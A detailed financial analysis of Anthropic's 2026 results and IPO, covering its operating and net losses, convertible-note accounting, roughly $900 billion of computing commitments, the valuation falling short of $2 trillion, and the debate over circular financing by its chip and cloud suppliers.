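Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months, though none exceeded 10%. Their combined share fell to 21% in the third quarter as the company grew and became less dependent on them, but losing one would still hurt revenue.

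Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. That rate is unlikely to last, because most of these customers were only starting to use Claude a year ago.

Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months. It would lose some of that revenue if it enforced those rules more strictly.

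### Why an operating profit became a loss

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the two quarters, but operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion, to $17.5 billion. Computing and infrastructure made up about $4.3 billion of that increase.

In the filing, Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity bought under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic usually reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Demand was higher than the company expected, so it had to buy more at short notice and at a higher price.

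The $5.0 billion is the total cost of this short-term capacity, about half of the quarter's computing expense. Anthropic would have had to pay for computing capacity under any contract, so only the extra cost of buying late was avoidable. If the same capacity had cost 12% less under long-term contracts, Anthropic would have saved $600 million and made a small operating profit.

The donation match was also large enough to cause the loss by itself. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The match uses no cash, but it still costs stockholders by diluting their stakes.

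Adjusted operating profit, which excludes the donation match, rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.46 billion but fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of computing and infrastructure expense, down from $2.08 in the second quarter but up from less than 70 cents in late 2025.

These ratios do not give Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Sacra pointed out that the computing expense also covers other work, such as developing new models. PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter, but did so before Anthropic published its accounts.

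### How a rising share price produced a $23.3 billion loss

The third-quarter net loss was $23.3 billion, about 40 times the operating loss. Of that, $21.9 billion came from revaluing convertible notes, chiefly Amazon's, and similar instruments.

Anthropic records these notes at fair value, an estimate of what they would sell for today. Because the notes can convert into shares, they become more valuable when the shares do. The notes are a debt of the company, so Anthropic records the increase as a loss.

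Suppose a company borrows $100 and gives the lender a note that can convert into 10 shares. The shares are worth $10 each, so the note is worth about $100. A year later, investors value the shares at $30 each. The lender could now convert the note into $300 of shares, so the note's fair value is about $300. The company's recorded debt has risen by $200, and it reports a $200 loss, although it has paid out no cash.

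If the lender converts, the company issues the 10 shares and the $300 debt disappears. If the share price instead fell to $20, the note's value would drop to $200 and the company would report a $100 gain. The company's net result therefore worsens on good news about the business and improves on bad news.

The existing owners bear a real cost, since the lender gets shares worth $300 for $100. But the fully diluted valuation already includes the shares that Anthropic could issue to holders of its notes. An investor who uses that valuation and also pays less because of the accounting loss would count the same cost twice.

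The charge was large because Anthropic's valuation rose so fast. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) described the resulting first-half loss of $80.7 billion as one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded.

OpenAI's net loss was also much larger than its operating loss. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion. Its operating loss was about 160% of revenue, compared with about 4% for Anthropic over nine months.

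Mowshowitz dismissed Anthropic's loss because the notes had in effect already become shares. That is a sensible way to judge the business, but Anthropic may record more such charges. Each $1 rise in the share price adds roughly $1.5 billion to the value of Amazon's remaining notes. If the shares end December well above their estimated value in September, Anthropic will probably report another very large net loss.

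### The $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases in its filing of 2 November. It raised the total to $900.9 billion eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of it is for computing and related infrastructure. Most of these costs do not yet appear in the company's results because Anthropic will record them as it receives and uses the capacity.

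The next table divides the larger total by period. The yearly averages are simple divisions, and the actual payments will be less even.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| After 2030, nearly all by 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's main computing suppliers are Google, Broadcom, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined total of at least $276 billion whether or not it uses their capacity, an arrangement known as "take-or-pay". Sean adds that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a late data center also delays payment.

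About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments was in arrangements that it or its suppliers could end, or that still had conditions to meet, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The SpaceX contracts, for example, have a 90-day notice period. The remaining commitments, about $682 billion or 76% of the total, are harder to get out of.

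The total also leaves some things out. Anthropic estimated that contracts without fixed dollar amounts could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

The company took on most of these obligations recently. Its purchase commitments, excluding leases, stood at about $314 billion in the third quarter, nearly six times the $55 billion it had at the end of 2025, according to Deutscher. A confidential draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September listed at least $518 billion of spending over a decade with six partners, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

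### A fixed bill or capacity that customers already need

Tully saw the commitments as the main weakness in otherwise strong accounts, because the costs are locked in and the sales are "far less certain". At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of purchases that Anthropic had not yet recorded as revenue, while Anthropic's own commitments to suppliers were about 65 times as large.

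Anthropic's revenue has to keep growing to cover its computing commitments. If revenue stayed at the October rate of $81 billion a year, the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 would take 87% of it, leaving about $10 billion for salaries and everything else. From late 2027 to 2030, the average computing bill of $117 billion a year would exceed that revenue. Keeping computing at 58% of revenue, its share in the third quarter, would then require about $200 billion of revenue a year, roughly two and a half times the October rate.

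The case for the commitments is that Anthropic has so far had too little computing capacity. In a single quarter, it bought $5.0 billion of capacity at a premium because customers wanted more than it had reserved. Demand for Claude Code and Cowork, a tool for delegating office work, surprised the company this year, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. In October, Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion and argued that Anthropic would need more.

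On this view, the long-term contracts should also improve profits. Anthropic told investors that cheaper long-term capacity would replace its short-term contracts as new data centers opened. Its agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use more computing than its other products, so demand for capacity could grow even without more customers.

The evidence of a shortage is strong for 2026 but much weaker for the end of the decade, when the bills are largest. Customers could switch to cheaper rivals, or Anthropic might have to cut prices faster than usage grows. Some of the capacity is for research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, which bring in no direct revenue.

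Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it had too little computing capacity and might not earn enough to pay for the capacity if it had too much, EconoTimes reported. He said the company planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expected to do better about nine times out of ten. Anthropic has signed most of its contracts since then, and whether they still fit such a cautious plan depends on its internal forecasts.

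Anthropic has enough money to survive a bad year or two. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and could borrow another $14.8 billion. The share sale and the suppliers' investment, which Anthropic completed on 20 November, added about $118 billion before fees. Together, the cash, investments and new money come to about $250 billion, which is three and a half times the commitments due by September 2027 and a little over half of those due by the end of 2030. If growth stalled, Anthropic would probably spend much of that money on unneeded computers, at stockholders' expense, long before it had trouble paying its bills.

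## Why the range fell short of $2 trillion

From August to early November, news reports put Anthropic's likely valuation at or near $2 trillion. The price range of 10 November valued the company at no more than $1.41 trillion fully diluted, about 30% less. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation might not top SpaceX*, called the planned offering both nearly unprecedented and "a disappointment". But the $2 trillion figure came from investors, and there is no sign that Anthropic ever stated it.

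### Where the figure came from

In mid-August, six of Anthropic's backers told the Financial Times they expected the company to list in October at $2 trillion or more. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch*, stressed that the number came from the backers' own financial models. Several of the backers said Anthropic's senior executives had not settled on a target, even in private.

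Headlines soon presented this expectation as a company plan, as in *Anthropic reportedly plans a $2 trillion IPO in October* (Edwards, 2026). The more cautious *Anthropic Could Seek $2 Trillion Valuation in Record IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026) also described the figure as one that Anthropic itself might seek.

The backers were extrapolating from rapid growth. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $47 billion in May, and they expected it to reach $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of the year. One argued that a company growing 800% a year should be worth at least 30 times its revenue, or $3 trillion.

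In *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*, Wang of Reuters reported that bankers and investors were looking even further ahead, valuing the company on its projection of $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028. A $2 trillion valuation is about ten times that projection.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, briefed investors that summer but "skirted the question of valuation", according to a Bloomberg report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it* (2026). The New York Times reported that the company's bankers had told investors Anthropic could raise more than $100 billion. In *Claude's Maker Could Pull Off the Biggest IPO in History, Surpassing SpaceX*, eWeek took that report to mean a valuation near $2 trillion.

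A company's valuation can't be worked out from the amount it raises without knowing what fraction it is selling. Raising $100 billion means selling 5% of a $2 trillion company or 7% of a $1.4 trillion one. The offering came to $93.5 billion with the banks' option, roughly what the bankers had expected. But the fully diluted valuation was only about $1.5 trillion, lower than others had inferred from the bankers' figure.

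Later in August, some investors' models reached $3 trillion, according to *Anthropic could raise $100bn, ten times Europe's largest listing in decades* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic's value for IPO reaches around $2tn due to the AI boom* (Kitson, 2026) reported that by 18 September, people trading pre-IPO stakes in the company also valued it at more than $2 trillion. In November, Nolan attributed the $2 trillion figure to "some news outlets" and linked to a Fortune article of 17 September. That article came five weeks after the backers spoke to the Financial Times, so the figure did not originate there.

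### How the talk came down

Investors were still talking about a valuation of almost $2 trillion around the end of September, according to Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO, $1.4 Trillion*. Reuters then reported that some saw $1.5 trillion as the high end. After technology stocks fell in early November, major investors pushed for a valuation closer to $1 trillion.

The decline in valuation estimates was uneven. In mid-October, an early investor was still forecasting a rise to $2.4 trillion (Tully, 2026, *An early Anthropic backer predicts a $2.4 trillion IPO pop, topping SpaceX*). On 27 October, *Anthropic's $2tn IPO bet divides analysts* (Mawson, 2026) cited a Reuters range of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion and noted that Anthropic had not confirmed it. A week later, *Anthropic's third quarter results* (Shao, 2026) described the same range as the valuation Anthropic "is seeking",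 although the company's latest filing still gave no price.

The reports generally did not specify a share count, so the table uses the two counts from 10 November to convert each valuation into a price per share. Anthropic's actual range was $70 to $78 a share.

| Valuation under discussion | Price per share if fully diluted | Price per share if basic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 trillion, from August | $111 | $153 |
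| $1.5 trillion, in the autumn | $83 | $115 |
| $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, shortly before the range | $67 to $72 | $92 to $99 |
| $1 trillion, after the fall in technology stocks | $55 | $76 |

The $2 trillion figure was probably based on the fully diluted share count. Private investors normally use that count, and the backers compared the figure with the $965 billion valuation from the private round in May.

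It is much less clear what investors meant by $1 trillion. *Anthropic sets a $1.4 trillion IPO target* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Dan Ives of the investment firm Yorkville Ives & Co. recommended a price of "roughly $1 trillion," counting only outstanding shares. If the major investors counted the same way, Anthropic's range gave them what they wanted, because its top was $1.02 trillion by that count. If they meant the fully diluted valuation, they were asking for about $55 a share, and Anthropic refused to come close to that price. Parekh took the second view and described the range as a counteroffer.

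### How much investors would pay for each dollar of revenue

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue. Investors often use it for fast-growing companies that do not yet have steady profits. In August, $2 trillion was about 31 times Anthropic's latest run-rate revenue of $65 billion. In November, $1.41 trillion was about 17 times its run-rate revenue of $81 billion.

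The exact multiples depend on which share count and revenue figure an analyst uses. The table is based on the assumptions that the $2 trillion was a fully diluted value and that the ratio of basic to fully diluted value was the same as in November. The last two rows use revenue from the latest full quarter, multiplied by four.

| Valuation divided by revenue | August, at $2 trillion | November, at $78 a share |
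| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully diluted, run-rate revenue | 31 | 17 |
| Basic, run-rate revenue | 22 | 13 |
| Fully diluted, latest quarter times four | 43 | 21 |
| Basic, latest quarter times four | 31 | 15 |

The multiple fell by roughly half in every row. Comparing August's fully diluted multiple of 31 with November's basic multiple of 13 would show a much bigger fall, but part of it would come from the switch from diluted to basic shares.

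Parekh argued that the price came down "a tad" while the business grew into it. Growth explains a little less than half of the fall in the ratio of valuation to run-rate revenue. If the valuation had stayed at $2 trillion, the rise in run-rate revenue to $81 billion would have lowered the ratio from 31 to 25. The lower valuation reduced it further, to 17.

The August backers, however, based their $2 trillion valuation on revenue that Anthropic did not have yet. It was only 17 to 20 times the run-rate revenue they expected by December. The top of the November range was a similar multiple of revenue the company had already reached.

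Both prices look lower next to those of the companies bankers used for comparison. Wang reported that in August the software company Palantir traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and the internet services company Cloudflare at 41.6 times. If Anthropic's 2026 revenue comes to between $53 billion and $58 billion, the top of its range was about 24 to 27 times that. But Palantir was one of the most expensive stocks on Wall Street, so a company could trade at a lower multiple and still be expensive.

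A $2 trillion valuation was harder to justify by profits. The average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on that exchange, traded at about 34 times its past year's earnings and 25 times its expected earnings. Gerut (2026) calculated in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* that a $2 trillion company would need a yearly profit of $59 billion to $79 billion to trade at those multiples. Even at $1.41 trillion, it would need roughly $41 billion to $56 billion, and Anthropic's operations were only about breaking even.

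Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, had argued that investors would price Anthropic instead of valuing it. Valuing a business means estimating the cash it will produce over its life. Pricing it means asking what people pay for similar businesses. For AI companies, that involves metrics such as run-rate revenue, which *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) called "buzzy". Such a price can fall by hundreds of billions of dollars when investors become less willing to pay high multiples, even if the business is doing well.

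### Whether $2 trillion was ever a price

One explanation for why Anthropic fell short of $2 trillion is that nobody had offered to buy or sell its shares in an IPO at that valuation. The six backers already owned shares, so they benefited if other people valued the company more highly. They also did not have to invest any money at the valuation they gave the newspaper.

The trading Kitson described is a better reason to take $2 trillion seriously, because people were at least trading the company's shares. But a few eager buyers can drive up the price in a private market when very little stock is for sale. Anthropic needed buyers for about $60 billion of shares at once, so it had to persuade many less eager investors.

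David Merkel of the investment firm Aleph Investments told Reuters at the time that Anthropic could get a $2 trillion valuation, but wondered "if it would stay there over time".

If $2 trillion was only investor talk, Anthropic did not miss a target of its own. But that does not explain why many of the same investors were naming lower figures by late October, before the company had published a range.

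### Slower growth and larger commitments

The $2 trillion figure depended on rapid growth, but in mid-October Anthropic gave investors third-quarter revenue figures that implied slower growth. The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* reported that this would probably limit the valuation and suggested that the company had waited too long to go public.

Run-rate revenue also points to slow growth in late summer. It rose from $65 billion at the end of July to about $71 billion in late September, or roughly $3 billion a month. To reach the backers' forecast of $100 billion to $120 billion by December, it needed to rise by $7 billion to $11 billion a month from the end of July. The comparison is approximate because the July figure came from Bloomberg's sources and the September figure from Anthropic's filing.

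Investors were learning more about Anthropic's costs at about the same time. A draft prospectus that leaked in September revealed losses, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses*. The draft also listed more than $500 billion of computing commitments, and the 2 November filing listed far more. Aman Verjee of the investment firm Practical Venture Capital told Forlini that the spending and the slower growth had together "given prospective buyers pause".

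The timing fits this explanation well. The leak and the third-quarter figures both came before some investors lowered their high end from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. On 3 November, two days before the worst of the fall in stocks, Shao reported that analysts were already doubtful. Even below $1.5 trillion, a lot would have to go right for buyers to beat the market.

Growth recovered in October, which complicates this explanation. Run-rate revenue rose by about $10 billion that month, and two more months like that would take it to about $101 billion, just within the range the backers had forecast in August. If slower growth had been the only problem, the October figure should have brought investors back toward $2 trillion. But Anthropic published it in the same filing as the price range, which may have been too late to affect the range. The figure could still have helped demand during the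 roadshow, when investors placed the orders that led to the $83 price.

The larger commitments are also ambiguous evidence, because Anthropic needed the capacity to reach its 2028 forecast. Lior Prosor of the venture capital firm Deep33 expected demand for computing to keep exceeding supply and saw the commitments as a reason to raise money.

### The fall in technology stocks

Democrats made large gains in the US midterm elections on Tuesday, 3 November. Investors feared this would bring stricter AI regulation and more opposition to new data centers. On Thursday, the Nasdaq stock index had its biggest one-day fall in 19 months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). Companies involved in building AI data centers led the decline, which Chapman (2026), in *Anthropic seeks valuation of about $1.3 trillion*, called a "brutal sell-off". The index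 fell 5.5% over the week, and nearly $2.5 trillion of market value was lost in one session.

This could affect Anthropic's price in two ways. The listed companies that investors compared it with had become cheaper, so the same comparison produced a lower valuation. Anthropic also depended on other companies to build data centers, and Verjee said some of the political trouble was in states where they were building, including Texas, Georgia and Ohio.

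On Monday, 9 November, shares in Nvidia, the AI chip company and one of the seven suppliers investing in Anthropic, fell more than 4%. Its board had opened an independent investigation after reports that a Chinese intelligence-gathering effort had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia said that Huang fully supported the review, and Beijing called the accusations baseless, Nolan reported.

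The Nvidia news probably had little effect on the range, because the one Anthropic filed on Tuesday was almost the same as the one it had sent its banks late on Monday and then withdrawn.

The wider market fall probably mattered more, but it was too late and too small to explain most of the gap. The low end of Reuters' range was already $1.5 trillion on 27 October, a week before the elections. A 5.5% fall from $2 trillion is $110 billion, less than a fifth of the $590 billion between $2 trillion and the top of the offering's range. Taking 5.5% off $1.5 trillion gives $1.42 trillion, almost exactly the top of the offering's range. The close match is partly luck, since $1.5 trillion was a loose estimate and many AI stocks fell further than the index.

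General worry about AI stocks was not enough on its own to bring the expected valuation below $2 trillion. Wang reported falls in many popular technology stocks as early as mid-August, when investors were still talking about $2 trillion. A longer decline might have done more damage than one bad week, however. The Straits Times described growing doubts during the second half of the year about AI companies' spending and debts, at a time of high interest rates.

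### A range that the banks could raise

The last explanation is that Anthropic and its banks asked for less than they expected to get, so that strong orders could push the price up. Darian Shirazi of the investment firm Gradient thought Anthropic was probably trying to secure good publicity and a rising share price after the IPO. Shirazi told Forlini that companies whose shares fall after pricing usually get months of negative press.

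The Financial Times provided some evidence for this by 11 November, one day after the range came out. It reported that the bankers were considering a price above the range, which could value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion or more. They may have had good reason from the start to think $78 was too low, but they could also have received strong early orders.

Ives urged caution because of market conditions rather than tactics. He wrote that technology stocks had been so volatile that a deal this size should start at about $1 trillion and move toward $1.2 trillion only if there were enough orders. He was counting outstanding shares, so his upper figure meant about $92 a share, well above the price Anthropic eventually chose.

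A low range can explain only the last part of the shortfall, because investors had lowered their estimates from $2 trillion before any range existed. Raising the price from $78 to $83 added about 6%, and reaching $2 trillion would have taken a further 34% increase.

First-day trading suggests that the banks had room to ask for more. *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about* (Tully, 2026) reports that IPO expert Jay Ritter estimated Anthropic gave up roughly $20 billion by selling below the market price. The opening price valued the company at about $2 trillion on a fully diluted basis, but the shares fell 13% by the close. A range well above $78 might therefore have worked, but investors who bought in the IPO at a $2 trillion valuation would probably have been losing money by the end of the day.

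## The suppliers' $26 billion and Amazon's notes

Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock at the IPO price. All seven make or rent out computing equipment that Anthropic relies on, so critics asked whether the suppliers were paying for their own sales. Amazon, another major supplier, did not take part in this deal. It already had a larger claim on the company through its convertible notes.

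### The terms of the placement

The deal was a private placement, a sale to chosen investors that a company does not register with the SEC. Each of the seven buyers made a separate commitment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), so none had to make up the money if another pulled out. The placement could close only if the IPO did, but Cape Fear Advisors found in the final prospectus that the IPO could close without the placement.

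The suppliers received non-voting Class N stock. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so the suppliers can eventually sell to the public. They signed no lock-up, the usual agreement not to sell for a set period after an IPO. But SEC rules still limit how soon they can resell the shares, because Anthropic did not register them.

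Anthropic paid the banks no underwriting discount on the placement, which saved it roughly $176 million at the IPO's rate of about 56 cents a share.

Because the suppliers had committed fixed sums, their $26 billion bought 313.3 million shares at $83, or 2.37% of the company, instead of the 351.4 million it would have bought at $74, the middle of the price range. Google's $10 billion bought about 14.7 million fewer shares than it would have at $74. Google had little reason to mind, because the extra $9 a share added about $15 billion to the value of the shares it already owned.

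Most of the $26 billion appears to have been promised earlier. Google bought its shares under a financing agreement from earlier in 2026. AMD's purchase was half of the $5 billion it had pledged in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026). Nvidia had agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors inferred that the placement fulfilled that agreement. If so, $22.5 billion came from earlier promises, and the placement is weak evidence of how attractive these companies found Anthropic's shares in November.

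### What Anthropic buys from its new investors

The table sets each investment beside what the buyer supplies. The sums are commitments over several years.

| Buyer | Investment | Shares at $83 | What Anthropic buys or depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $10 billion | 120.5 million | Cloud computing and chips, at least $121.3 billion |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | 120.5 million | AI chips, largely through cloud companies |
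| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30.1 million | AI chips, up to two gigawatts of capacity from 2027 |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | 12.0 million | Rent on AI chips, about $125.2 billion over five years |
| Micron | $1 billion | 12.0 million | Fast memory that goes into AI chips |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | 12.0 million | Cloud computing, at least $47.2 billion through June 2033 |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | 6.0 million | Manufacture of chips that other companies design |

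The Broadcom figure covers one lease arrangement. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, put Anthropic's Broadcom leases at $161.2 billion, a total that may include other leases. Anthropic also owes Amazon at least $110 billion, as Sean reported from the 2 November filing.

The suppliers depend on Anthropic to different degrees. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the yearly value of Anthropic's spending commitment to each supplier with that supplier's total revenue. The commitment came to 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Google's parent, Alphabet. It came to about 39% for Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic but took no part in the placement.

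Broadcom therefore has the most at stake among the seven, although it made one of the smallest investments. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would earn $21 billion in AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to James of Tom's Hardware.

### Amazon's notes

Amazon's notes have a principal, the amount Anthropic originally borrowed, of $6.2 billion. They convert into a fixed 1,840,444,962 Class N shares, or about $3.37 a share. Because the conversion price does not rise with the market, a higher IPO price helped Amazon but hurt the placement buyers on their new shares.

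| Share price | Shares the suppliers' $26 billion buys | Value of the shares from Amazon's notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $70 | 371.4 million | $128.8 billion |
| $74 | 351.4 million | $136.2 billion |
| $78 | 333.3 million | $143.6 billion |
| $83 | 313.3 million | $152.8 billion |

At $83, the shares were worth about 25 times the principal.

Amazon could not convert all the notes at once because its agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership at 12% and Amazon chose not to waive the cap. Notes for about 293 million shares converted at the IPO. The rest, for about 1.55 billion shares, became "rollover notes". At the end of each quarter, as many of these convert as the cap allows. More can convert when Amazon sells shares or Anthropic issues new ones to others.

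The rollover notes protect Amazon if the shares collapse. They convert at the lowest of $3.37, the IPO price and a ten-day average of the market price. If the share price fell below $3.37, a 96% drop from $83, Amazon would receive more shares.

After the offering, Amazon held 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of those outstanding. That is above the 12% cap, so the cap is probably based on a wider share count. Amazon's shares would be exactly 12% of about 16.1 billion, which is close to the number outstanding plus employees' options and awards. If Amazon could convert everything it holds, it would own 23.6% of the company.

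Google held 1.77 billion shares, or 13.4%, after the placement, and its stake was capped at 14.99%. Fortune (2026), citing court documents, reported that Google had held roughly 14% before the IPO. At $83 a share, Google's stake was worth about $147 billion, and Amazon's shares and remaining notes were together worth about $289 billion.

At the end of September, Anthropic recorded the notes for Amazon's loan as a debt of $130.5 billion, while Amazon recorded them as an asset worth $146.2 billion. Some difference is normal, because a borrower's estimate accounts for the risk that it will not pay. Cape Fear Advisors found no explanation for a gap as large as $15.7 billion. At the IPO price, the notes were worth more than either estimate.

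### The charge of circular finance

Investors were worried about circular deals a year before the IPO. Bloomberg published *Anthropic Investments Add to Fears About Circular AI Deals* (2025) around the time that Microsoft and Nvidia promised Anthropic up to a combined $15 billion. In these deals, suppliers give money to a customer that then spends it with them. The concern is that this makes both sides look stronger than outside demand would justify.

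Suppose a chipmaker invests $100 in an AI company, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $40 to make. The chipmaker reports $100 of sales and $60 of profit. But it has only got its own $100 back, and it has spent $40 on making the chips in return for a stake in the AI company. That stake may be worth far more than $100 if the AI company finds plenty of paying customers. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker has given away its chips and made no real profit on them.

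Suppliers fund Anthropic, and a more direct example than the placement is Broadcom's agreement in March to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent on chips. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic can never draw this money as cash. The 9% interest is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

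Broadcom also supports other lenders. According to Campbell and Pau of The Information, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone joined it in a venture to pay for a gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic, and Broadcom provided a financial backstop for the $35 billion chip order. Campbell and Pau called this a risky way to boost demand for Broadcom's chips. In *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, Cape Fear Advisors noted that Broadcom was both designing the chips and guaranteeing the debt that paid for them.

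Some suppliers are borrowing too. AMD raised $4.75 billion in its largest dollar bond sale a few weeks after its pledge to Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale*). The bond sale and the pledge are similar in size, but that alone does not show that AMD borrowed the money for Anthropic.

Suppliers' money is harder to trace once Anthropic has it, because cash from investors mixes with cash from customers. The exception is Broadcom's notes, which Anthropic can use only to pay Broadcom. Google and Amazon have also tied some of their funding to milestones. Rijo found that Google's milestones depend on Anthropic's revenue and Amazon's on computing capacity, though Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts. A capacity target is closer than a revenue target to paying a customer to buy.

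The most disputed part of the charge is that the placement makes Anthropic's business look stronger. Investors' money does not count as revenue, so the placement can inflate Anthropic's sales only indirectly, if cheap funding lets the company sell Claude below cost. The economist Baker (2026) wrote in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* that backing from Amazon and Google had another indirect effect, making other investors more willing to put money in.

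The suppliers' accounts benefit more directly. Baker calculated that roughly half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026 came from gains on Anthropic. Amazon's shares traded at about 21 times its reported earnings, but close to 40 times its earnings from operations. Baker did not object to a company investing in a promising customer, but complained that investors could mistake one-off gains on shares for profits from the suppliers' own businesses.

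Nigel Green, head of the financial advice firm deVere Group, described a longer route that money can take in *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO puts AI’s circular money machine on trial* (Gibson, 2026): Nvidia owns a stake in SpaceX, SpaceX buys Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic rents the resulting computing power. An unnamed customer supplied $5.0 billion, or 34.5%, of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

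Green compared these deals to the telecoms boom around 2000, when equipment makers lent heavily to customers who later ran out of money. The comparison fits Broadcom's notes better than the placement, because Anthropic must repay a loan but not money raised by selling shares, so the placement cannot push it into default. The suppliers could still lose what they paid for the shares, as could the funds and pension schemes that buy them later. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) extended the concern to people who own no AI stocks but would suffer in a wider downturn.

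### How much demand comes from outside

The $26 billion placement is too small to sustain Anthropic's spending. It equals about 3% of the company's $900.9 billion of commitments and would cover less than eight months of computing at the third quarter's rate. Adding Broadcom's $42 billion of notes and the $35 billion order it supports brings the total to $103 billion, or 11% of the commitments, assuming none of the money overlaps. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

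In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) counted at least $582 billion that Anthropic must pay to Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, and argued that these obligations are effectively debts. About $472 billion of that is due to the four companies that together invested $14.5 billion in the placement. Their investment is small compared with the orders it could help secure.

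Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence of outside demand. Its five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so no other customer accounted for more than 5%. Even if Amazon and the seven placement buyers were the eight largest customers, they could have accounted for at most 40%, leaving at least $20 billion from others. At October's pace of sales, the remaining 60% would be about $49 billion a year, nearly twice the suppliers' one-time investment.

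EconoTimes reported that about 44% of revenue came through the cloud companies' marketplaces, which is why PitchBook could call Amazon and Google both the largest investors and the largest "revenue counterparties". But the marketplaces are a sales channel. If Anthropic counted the three cloud companies as the customers for those sales, at least one would account for more than 10% of revenue, and none did, so most of the money comes from the businesses using Claude.

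Some of those businesses may themselves depend on the AI boom. Some could be startups spending money from investors, perhaps including the same suppliers, and the published figures do not separate them from customers such as banks and drug companies.

Scherer doubted that outside demand could support the commitments. Several studies found that most businesses had earned little from AI. One of them also found that the share of Americans using it at work fell from 46% in the summer of 2025 to 33% a year later. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold over roughly the same period, so the number of people using AI at work is a poor guide to its sales. The studies of returns are more troubling, because customers who gain nothing from Claude will eventually stop paying for it.

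*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that computing cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. In early 2025, customers' payments could have covered at most half of the computing bill, so investors were paying for much of what suppliers sold to Anthropic. By 2026, customers were paying enough to cover the whole bill, with money left for other costs.

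The accusation of circular financing was therefore strong for 2025 but is much weaker for 2026. It could become strong again because most of the Broadcom rent and other large commitments fall due later. If Anthropic's sales do not keep up with those commitments, its suppliers might have to choose between funding its purchases and losing the orders.

### Evidence that could settle the argument

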